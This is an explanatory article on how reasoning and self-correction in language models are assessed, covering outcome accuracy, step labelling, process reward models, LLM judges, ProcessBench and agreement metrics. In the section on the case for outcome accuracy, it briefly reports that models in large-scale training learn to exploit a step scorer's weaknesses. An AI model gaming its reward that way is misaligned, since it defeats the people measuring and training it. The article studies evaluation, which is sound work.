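# Assessing reasoning and self-correction in language models, and why there is no standard metric

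## What is being assessed, and why the final answer is not enough

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps may run to thousands of tokens, and the model often recomputes a number, abandons an approach or returns to an earlier line in them. The visible text of these steps is the reasoning trace. Developers mostly report results for such models as outcome accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. Outcome accuracy doesn't measure whether the steps were sound, whether the model can find an error in them, or whether its revisions help.

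### A right answer from two wrong steps

A school has 9 boxes of pencils and buys 3 more. Each box holds 15 pencils. The school gives 40 pencils away and divides the rest equally among 7 classes. How many pencils does each class get? Suppose a model writes:

1. 9 + 3 = 12 boxes.
2. 12 × 15 = 170 pencils.
3. 170 − 40 = 140 pencils left.
4. 140 ÷ 7 = 20 pencils for each class.

Step 2 is ten too low because the product is 180, and step 3 is ten too high because 170 − 40 is 130. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 20 is correct and the trace gets full marks for outcome accuracy.

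Checking this trace requires three abilities. Error detection means telling whether reasoning contains an error, and here "yes" is enough. Error localisation means identifying the step where the first error occurs, here step 2. Correction means rewriting the reasoning to remove the errors. When a model revises its own reasoning or answer, this is usually called self-correction.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might miss the error in step 2, notice that 170 − 40 is 130, and then calculate 130 ÷ 7, or about 18.6. It has detected an error and repaired it correctly, but it has named the wrong step as the first error and turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model that repairs both steps ends with the original answer, 20, so its outcome accuracy does not improve.

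The split also shows up in experiments. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected traces from Google's PaLM 2 model and had annotators mark only the first mistake in each, since later mistakes may depend on it. The models they tested were poor at finding that mistake. But when the researchers gave PaLM 2 its location and had it continue afresh from there, 44% of its wrong answers on one set of puzzles became right, compared with 20% when they picked the restarting point at random. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that even models with high final-answer scores often fail to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution.

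### When the checking happens, and with what help

A model can check its work while it reasons. For example, it may write 170, then "wait, 12 × 15 is 180", and continue. The user receives a single answer, and the abandoned number appears only in the trace. A user or a program can also ask the model, in a separate request, to review a finished answer and revise it if needed. This second pass leaves two answers to compare. In post-hoc review, the author of the reasoning, another model or a person examines it after it is finished. When the reviewer is not the author, the review may produce a verdict but no revision, and the test measures the reviewer's ability.

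A reasoning model may correct itself before giving its first answer, and again when asked to revise it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes reasoning models in its tests of a second pass, with the caveat that for them the test measures additional revision after earlier deliberation. A small gain from the second pass could mean that the model is bad at revising, or that it had already fixed what it could.

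An assessment also has to specify where the feedback comes from. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) separates feedback that a model gives itself from external feedback, which may come from other models, tools such as a code interpreter, or reference works. Self-correction is intrinsic when the model gets no new information from tools, people or an answer key. In the pencil problem, a model that only rereads its four steps is attempting intrinsic self-correction. A model that uses a calculator is not, nor is one that gets the message "your answer is wrong" from a program with the answer key. On a question with two options, that message alone reveals the correct answer.

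Gains with external feedback are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) gives this as the reason for testing intrinsic self-correction directly. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own output had led to successful self-correction on general tasks. It also found that self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, and after large-scale fine-tuning (further training for the purpose).

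### From Self-Refine to reasoning models

Much of the early interest goes back to two methods from March 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but accuracy on school mathematics only went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The criticism explains the small gain in mathematics, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a reflection on a failed attempt and then try again, and reached 91% on a programming test where GPT-4 alone had scored 80%. Most of the *Reflexion* setups were not intrinsic, though, because the signal of failure came from running code, from the task environment or, for factual questions, from a comparison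 with the correct answer.

The sceptical replies came in October. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that gains of this kind vanished without the answer key. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 small graph-colouring puzzles, in which no two linked points may share a colour. GPT-4 solved 16 at the first attempt, but only 1 when it criticised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. It produced a correct colouring along the way in 40 of the puzzles but, as its own checker, recognised none of them. When a program checked the answers instead, GPT-4 solved nearly 40, and telling it only to "try again" worked about as well as listing all the errors. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that performance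 also collapsed under self-criticism and improved with a sound checker across three kinds of puzzle and planning problem.

Reasoning models moved the revision inside the trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well). According to OpenAI, o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded a first version, R1-Zero, only for giving correct final answers and following a fixed output format. Nobody taught the model to check itself, yet as training went on its traces grew longer, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and the model began to re-examine earlier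 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The case against outcome accuracy

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that accuracy on final answers is not enough to establish reasoning, because different processes can produce the same correct answer. They define reasoning as a search in which the results of earlier steps determine both the next step and when to stop. Two weaker processes can also produce correct answers. The first is memorisation, the near-exact retrieval of text seen in training. Their example is a multiple-choice question asking which fallacy treats a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had never met the phrase "appeal to ignorance" could not derive it from the question. The second is what they call comprehension, a learned association that survives a change of wording. When asked where Sammy might go to be where the people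 are, a model can choose "populated areas" because it associates the phrase with "people", without following a chain of steps.

Training data can change which of these classes a problem belongs to. The authors suggest that a model that has seen three school word problems may have to search for the solution to a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. If the test question itself was in the training data, the model only needs to retrieve the answer. The score looks the same in every case, and a drop in the score gives little indication of the cause.

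They propose examining the trace, the steps a model writes out. A network performs a bounded amount of computation for each token, so they argue that a search of unpredictable length has to continue in written steps. Outsiders can read those steps, but mostly cannot inspect the inner workings of leading models. They sort claims about reasoning into levels by the evidence behind them. At level 0, there are only final answers. At level 1, the researchers also publish a trace, but nobody has tested it. At level 2, someone has checked the steps, by calculation or a proof checker where possible and otherwise against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This check establishes validity, meaning that the steps are correct, but not faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.

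Language models can reach right answers through wrong steps. Tyen and colleagues collected 300 traces on logical-deduction puzzles, of which 255 ended in a wrong answer. Annotators found a logical mistake in 294 traces, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came with one. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 traces from three small models and reports that between 50% and 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The paper counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. A different cut-off would change these percentages, and they may not hold for larger models.

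Chance cancellation, as in the pencil problem, is only one way for this to happen. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines "miracle steps", where a derivation breaks down and then jumps to the correct result. When the researchers had models answer without showing any steps, the correct answer was among the most likely candidates often enough to suggest that the models were recalling it. This happened most on problems where a miracle step had occurred. Lucky guessing is a poor explanation, since an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

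### The case for it

Most people who give a model a problem want the right number or a working program, and care about the steps only as far as they affect that result. Answers are also easy to check. DeepSeek's researchers compared numerical answers by a fixed rule and ran programs against test cases. They decided against process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a reasoning trace, because they had observed that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, and because retraining the scorer takes computing power. They also suspected that holding a model to human patterns of reasoning would keep it from finding better ones. For some systems, outsiders can assess little beyond the final answer. OpenAI, for example, chose to hide o1's raw trace and show users a summary.

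Errors also won't keep cancelling out over a large enough test. A model that multiplies and subtracts as in the pencil trace will get most other problems wrong, so its accuracy over many new problems indirectly measures how reliable its reasoning is. Nwadike and colleagues answer three rival views (that researchers should measure reasoning inside the network, that traces may be unfaithful, and that reasoning requires a model of the world), but they don't answer this argument. Their point about training data is an objection to old, public test questions more than to outcome accuracy itself, and they recommend tests that can generate new problems.

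Users cannot learn from an average over many problems which answer to trust, and developers cannot learn from it which step keeps failing. Some tasks also have no short answer to compare with a key. A mathematical proof, for example, consists of its steps, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to verify its own proofs in order to overcome the limits of rewarding final answers. Outcome accuracy is the natural first measure where fresh problems with known answers exist. It helps least when nobody knows the answer when the model is used, as is usually the case when someone asks for a diagnosis or a legal opinion.

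### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

If an assessment grades reasoning steps as well as the final answer, a person or a model has to judge those steps, and the judge's accuracy has to be measured too. Suppose experts have established that 20 of 100 solutions contain an error. A model reviews all 100 and flags 25, of which 15 contain an error.

| | Error present | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
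| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged solutions that really contain an error: 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of faulty solutions that the reviewer flags: 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

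Plain accuracy is 85%, since 15 + 70 of the 100 verdicts are right. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a reviewer who never flags anything would score 80%, with a recall of zero.

F1 can also overstate performance when errors are common. In the data that Tyen and colleagues used, 85% of the traces ended in a wrong answer. They computed F1 separately for the labels "wrong" and "right", then averaged the two, weighted by how often each label occurs. Calling every trace wrong gives a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1 on "wrong", for an F1 of 0.92, and an F1 of zero on "right". The weighted average is 0.85 × 0.92, or 0.78. GPT-4 scored 0.73 when reading whole traces of multi-step arithmetic.

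Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the model and the experts agree on 85 of 100 solutions. The model flags 25% of solutions and the experts flag 20%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag a solution in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cases and neither would in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so they would agree 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the reviewer who never flags anything. Kappa treats both raters alike, whereas precision and recall take one side's labels as the truth, so kappa also suits two experts of equal standing. For panels of three or more, Tyen and colleagues used a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, and found values between 0.979 and 0.998 among their annotators. They had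 picked tasks in which mistakes are unambiguous, so these values are close to the highest one could expect.

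## Scoring a written chain of reasoning

### What counts as a step

To grade a trace step by step, an assessor must first divide it into steps. The steps in the pencil trace were numbered, but most traces have no numbering, so researchers usually divide them with a formatting rule. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues split solutions at every blank line. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained their model to start each step on a new line. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) notes that a trace's layout depends on the text the model learned from, so one model's "step" may be much larger than another's.

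*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning more finely. It splits the sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two, because the first half is a calculation and the second is a plan to check it. Divided this way, an average trace from the reasoning model QwQ on an AIME problem has 456 pieces.

The size of the steps can determine whether a grader finds an error. Steps 2 and 3 of the pencil trace each contain an error. If an assessor merges them, the merged step starts with 12 boxes and ends with 140 pencils left, which is correct because 12 × 15 − 40 = 140. A grader who compares only the start and end of that step finds nothing wrong. Step-level scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both studies divide their traces in the same way.

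### Four criteria

Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers used many overlapping terms for the quality of a step. They sorted these terms into four criteria. The failing steps below are for the pencil problem.

| Criterion | Requirement | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The step agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it | "Each box holds 12 pencils." (The question gives 15.) |
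| Validity | The step contains no error of logic or calculation | "12 × 15 = 170." |
| Coherence | Earlier steps have supplied what the step needs | "140 ÷ 7 = 20", written straight after step 1, before anything has introduced the 140 |
| Utility | The step helps to reach the correct answer | "12 boxes would divide equally among 6 classes." |

A step can fail several of these criteria at once. Suppose a model writes that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The step is ungrounded if a supplied document gives the correct year, 1955, and it is also invalid if the model has already written that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

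A step can be valid in a strict sense, meaning the earlier steps entail it, or in a loose sense, meaning it doesn't contradict them. "The school gave the pencils away on a Monday" is valid only in the loose sense.

Coherence is the most subjective of the four, since people disagree about how much a writer may skip. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example "A part of something is present in that something", which one set of annotations marks as a necessary step and another as unnecessary. The step "140 ÷ 7 = 20" in the table is incoherent where it stands but still valid, because a reader could work out the 140 from the question.

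A step can also be valid but useless, like the remark about 6 classes. Lightman and colleagues ran into this when they collected human labels. Their labellers marked a correct step "positive" if it made progress and "neutral" if it didn't, and marked all other steps "negative". In an early phase, the labellers rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a similar middle label, "OK", for steps that repeat known information or offer encouragement such as "Good job!". An assessor who scores steps only on validity rewards this padding. Conversely, an invalid step can lead to the right answer, as step 3 of the pencil trace does by bringing the total back to 140.

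Under both sets of instructions, a step with a calculation that is hard to verify gets the lowest label even if it is correct, so the labels partly measure how easy a step is to check.

A grader that does well on one criterion may do badly on another. In the results that Lee and Hockenmaier reanalysed, skill at judging groundedness was a poor predictor of skill at judging validity, but graders good at judging validity strongly tended to be good at judging coherence too. They also warn that many papers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the question and the earlier steps, a mixture of groundedness and validity, rather than agreement with the computation behind the answer.

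### Mechanical checks and entailment models

The scorer that needs the fewest resources is an ordinary program. A calculator can recompute 12 × 15 and flag 170 as the wrong answer. But it would pass "12 + 15 = 27 pencils", where the sum is right but the problem calls for multiplication. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a more general version, in which every step calls an operation with declared input and output types, and a program checks each call against the declaration. This doesn't require anyone to label steps, but a wrong number of the right type can still pass.

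Where a reference solution exists, a program can also check whether the step's numerical result appears in it. An entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, can compare the step's text with the solution instead. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on 160 hand-labelled steps from school mathematics. Matching numbers gave the right label for 75.0% of the steps, a small entailment model for 61.3%, and a larger one for 75.6%. Both methods can reject a sound step because it belongs to a different route from the one in the reference solution.

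Entailment models are better suited to judging groundedness than to judging validity. In one set of results in the survey, an off-the-shelf entailment model did well at checking steps against the source but scored more than 10 points below language models at judging validity. What such a model learned to do is closer to comparing a claim with a document than to following a derivation.

### Formal proof checkers

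A formal proof checker is a program that accepts an argument only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It settles whether the argument is valid, provided that someone has written the argument in the checker's language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used two such tools to label steps. For logic problems, it turned each step into a separate inference and checked it with the solver Z3. For school mathematics, a small language model wrote formal statements for the proof assistant Isabelle.

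Much harder arguments can be checked the same way. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A referee doesn't have to follow every line of a proof in this form to know that it is valid.

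A checker cannot test whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Suppose a translator turns "buys 3 more" into three more pencils instead of three more boxes. The school then has 9 × 15 + 3 = 138 pencils and gives 40 away, leaving 98. The checker would accept a valid proof that each class gets 14, so someone still has to compare the statement with the question. For a famous conjecture, experts can read a short statement closely and leave the long proof to the machine. For an ordinary trace, someone or something has to translate the steps as well, and a wrong translation can hide a bad step or make a good one look wrong.

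### Process reward models and human labels

A process reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer for the step scores. It is quick to run once trained, so most of the cost is in labelling the training data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used human labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route.

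Lightman and colleagues mostly picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since these were certain to expose a mistake in the scoring. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the full dataset reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The dataset is useful for training a scorer, but it doesn't show how often the underlying model makes errors, because the solutions were not a random sample.

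The researchers tested the scorer by having it pick the best of 100 solutions to each question in a set taken from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams. The chosen answer was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. This is good evidence that step labels help in choosing answers, but only indirect evidence that the scorer rates the steps themselves correctly.

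### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with a sampling procedure. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it several times. They then compared the final answers with the key. With N continuations, the step gets one of two labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

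soft label = number of continuations that reach the correct answer / N

Suppose the completer starts from "12 × 15 = 170" and one of eight continuations corrects the error and reaches the correct answer, 20. The soft label is 1/8, or 0.125, but the hard label is 1, so the wrong step counts as correct.

On the 160 hand-labelled steps, hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of continuations rose. *Athena* (2025) describes how a strong completer can rescue a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a correct step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes part of the inflation to self-correction by the sampling model. This makes reasoning models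 awkward completers, because the better they are at recovering from errors, the weaker the evidence their success provides that the starting step was correct.

Wang and colleagues say the procedure is cheaper than human labelling, but it still takes a lot of computing. They labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight continuations per step, which would be about 35 million continuations if each solution had ten steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the sampling by starting in the middle of the solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, the search for the first error moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first half. For a solution with 16 steps, this takes four rounds of sampling instead of 16. This search assumes that if a continuation from one step succeeds, all the steps before it are correct, which the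 pencil example contradicts.

Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a sampled label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, while a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the step is correct. They trained models on three kinds of label and gave them two tests. In the first, the model picked the best of eight solutions, and the researchers checked only the final answer. In the second, ProcessBench, the model had to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none.

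| Source of the labels | Solutions used for training | Right answers, best of eight (%) | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 samples | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. Human labels were the best for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset, and the worst for picking answers. The differences in picking answers are small, though, and a plain majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. Choosing a step scorer by the answers it picks could therefore favor the one that is worst at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues got a better training set by keeping only solutions for which the sampling procedure and the language model judge agreed on where the error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and a model trained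 on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades text against stated criteria. It needs no training on step labels, and an assessor can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions. The judge writes its verdict as text, which most systems then convert into a label or a number, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). The judge can give one verdict on the whole trace, name the first wrong step, or grade each step in turn.

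Judging steps separately gets expensive with long traces. A trace of 456 pieces needs hundreds of requests, and each may have to include everything written so far. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues shortened the requests by showing their judge only the earlier steps that the current one directly depended on. This saves money, but the judge will miss a contradiction with any step not linked to the current one.

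### How far people agree on step labels

An automatic scorer's value depends on the labels behind it, and human labels have errors too. Lightman and colleagues tested applicants on 30 questions and admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They kept inserting test questions during the work and removed labellers whose quality slipped. The 75% threshold is a minimum for agreement with the researchers' labels and doesn't measure how often two labellers agreed with each other.

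Agreement between annotators seems to depend on what they have to judge. It was almost perfect for the puzzles that Tyen and colleagues chose because mistakes in them are unambiguous. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also report high agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 for the type of each step and 0.92 for the links between steps. But their annotators labelled what each step does, not whether it is correct, and all received the same division into steps, which removed one source of disagreement.

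*PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that search for documents before answering. The researchers relabelled 50 traces by hand and agreed with a language model's step labels 84% of the time. A separate audit with frontier models gave a kappa of 0.82 for steps that state an answer, 0.52 for search steps and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where raters had to decide whether the text added "new useful information". The raters in this audit were models, not people, and reasoning steps made up only 10% of it. Still, raters would understandably disagree more about whether a remark is useful than about whether 12 × 15 is 170.

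### From step scores to one number

Once each step has a score, an assessor often wants a single score for the whole chain. Suppose chain A scores 0.9 on each of its five steps, while chain B scores 1 on the first four and 0.6 on the last.

| | Chain A | Chain B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.92 | B |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |

Taking the mean of the step scores treats the steps as separate pieces of work. The mean suits feedback on general quality, but it can hide a fatal error in a long trace. If one step scores 0 and the other 99 score 1, the mean is still 0.99. Taking the minimum assumes that a trace is only as good as its worst step, and ignores the other scores. The product can be read as the probability that every step is correct, provided that each score is the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps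 are.

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, and Wang and colleagues used the minimum. The choice made little difference when Lightman and colleagues selected among 1,860 solutions per problem. When neutral steps counted as positive, the product gave 78.2% correct answers and the minimum 77.6%. When they counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. With so many candidates, several good solutions probably rank near the top under either rule, but that doesn't help someone grading a single trace.

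The product also falls as the number of steps rises. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. If an assessor cuts a trace into 456 pieces and scores each at 0.99, the product is about 0.01. If the same text were cut into ten larger steps, each scored at 0.99, the product would be about 0.90. Any comparison of products therefore depends on how the assessor divided the text.

Scores from sampled continuations need different treatment because each one already estimates the whole solution's chance of success. Suppose the completer solves a hard problem half the time from any correct step. Four correct steps then each score about 0.5, but their product is only 0.06 because multiplying counts the same difficulty four times. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last step's score in this case. They found that it worked better than the product or the minimum for models trained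 on sampled labels, but worse for models trained on human or LLM-judge labels.

The same paper also reports that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, usually the one with the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If a solution's score is the minimum or product of such a model's step scores, it is largely a judgement of the answer, even though it looks like a score for the reasoning.

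### Steps that follow an error

In a variant of the pencil trace, only the multiplication is wrong. The model writes 9 + 3 = 12, then 12 × 15 = 170, then 170 − 40 = 130, and then 130 ÷ 7 = 18.6. The last two calculations are right for the numbers they start from. Researchers have at least three ways to label them.

- *Stop at the first error.* Lightman and colleagues ended the labelling there in the main phase of PRM800K, which kept costs down. Two steps get a label, and one of the two is correct, or 50%.
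- *Mark everything from the first error onwards as wrong.* *AutoPRM* (2024) does this for significant errors. One step in four is correct, or 25%.
- *Judge each step on its own.* Three steps in four are correct, or 75%.

The same trace can therefore score 25%, 50% or 75% for correct steps. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) avoids having to choose between these scores by separating native errors, which arise in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps based on a wrong premise. The trace has one native error and two accumulation errors, which is a more useful description than any of the three percentages.

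Other tasks need finer rules. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) covers reasoning about sound recordings. If a model wrongly reports a dog's bark, a later step that only restates this can still count as correct. A step that uses the bark to choose an answer is wrong, but the annotators record it as a consequence of the earlier mistake, not a new error of logic. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, an early error does not automatically make later steps wrong. This is sensible because a wrong temperature in one step may have no bearing on how to label the tubes in another.

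Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they often retract their errors. If a model writes 170 and then "wait, 12 × 15 is 180", the first step is invalid, but the answer no longer depends on it. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing methods give such a step low marks for both validity and utility, even when the correction is sound. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge the steps in traces from three reasoning models and followed the links from each wrong step. They found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was right anyway, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The exact shares depend on an automatic judge and automatic links, but the gap between all errors and those that led to a wrong answer is large enough that a raw count of errors would be a poor guide to whether the final argument holds.

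Some false steps are also deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes something false in order to refute it, and a model working through cases may assume each possibility in turn. Marking such an assumption false would penalise a sound method, so a grader has to judge whether it was reasonable to explore and whether the steps after it follow.

To judge whether an answer is well supported, an assessor should score only the steps it depends on. If the aim is to measure how often the model makes errors, the assessor should also count the errors it retracted and report them separately from those that remained.

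A scorer can also keep track of recovery as it reads. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a model to estimate two probabilities for each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was sound so far. The repair probability is the chance that it fixes an error that was still open. If p is the probability that the reasoning is currently free of unresolved errors, each step updates it as follows:

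new p = old p × (1 − break) + (1 − old p) × repair

Suppose p is 1 after the first step of the pencil trace, and the model gives "12 × 15 = 170" a break probability of 0.9. Then p falls to 0.10. If the next step corrects 170 to 180, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, p rises to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.8 ≈ 0.82. A product of step scores could not rise after the error.

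When Gan and colleagues fixed the repair probability at zero, performance fell on all four of their tests, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Modelling repair therefore brought only a modest gain, even though it matches how reasoning models work. One possible reason is that their human labels came from PRM800K, where labelling mostly stops at the first error, so the model had to learn about recovery mainly from whether the final answers were right.

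## Testing whether a model can find errors in a solution

A process reward model or an LLM judge can grade reasoning only if it can find the errors. The standard test gives a model, called the verifier, a problem and a finished solution divided into steps. The verifier returns the number of the first wrong step or a code for "no error", and a program compares this with a label from human experts. For the pencil trace, the correct answer is step 2. A verifier that returns step 3 gets no credit, even though step 3 is also wrong. Most test solutions come from models other than the verifier, so the test measures how well the verifier finds errors in other models' work.

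### How researchers build and label the tests

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,400 solutions that many later studies use for comparison. The problems come from four public collections: GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic; MATH, which contains harder problems; and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because the layouts varied, the researchers had another model divide them all into steps of similar size. They then selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

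Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. Three experts first labeled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three had given the same label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts gave the same label. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

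| Part of ProcessBench | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | Right answers with a flawed step | Score of GPT-4o | Score of o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 53.5 | 82.4 |

The experts found an error in more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions that had reached the right answer. This is further evidence against relying on outcome accuracy for hard problems, at least with the models of 2024.

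The labels are less certain for hard problems. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions kept in the set, the first three experts all agreed in only 47.8% of cases, compared with 95.9% for sound GSM8K solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. A verifier that finds a real error the experts overlooked would lose marks for it, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. The test also leaves out solutions on which the experts couldn't agree, though a verifier would face such cases in everyday use.

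### The ProcessBench score

The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names the correct first error, and b the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

This F1 uses b in place of precision, so it differs from the F1 that combines precision and recall. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the balanced F1 to avoid confusion.

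| Verifier | Flawed solutions (a) | Sound solutions (b) | Plain average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 64.3 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70.0 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

Verifiers A and B have the same plain average, but A loses almost six points under the harmonic mean because its two accuracies are far apart. The harmonic mean penalises a verifier that rejects or accepts too much, and the penalty grows with the imbalance. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct accepted 97.3% of the sound solutions but located only 19.5% of the first errors. Its plain average would be 58.4, but its F1 is 32.5.

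The F1 score, here the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, doesn't show which accuracy is higher. Suppose a company checks 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are flawed. Verifier A locates 90 of the errors but also rejects 450 sound solutions. Verifier B, with the two accuracies swapped, locates 50 errors and rejects 90 sound solutions. Both have an F1 of 64.3, but someone who has to follow up on every rejection would probably prefer B, while someone checking a bridge design might prefer A because it misses fewer errors. Anyone choosing a verifier therefore needs both accuracies as well as the score.

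The balance between catching errors and accepting sound solutions depends partly on how strict a verifier is. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that they could make a verifier stricter or more lenient without training it, by adjusting its internal activity just before it discussed each step. When they applied the same adjustment everywhere, the verifier got better at finding errors and worse at accepting sound solutions, or the reverse. A moderate difference between two verifiers' scores may therefore come from their strictness as much as from their mathematical ability.

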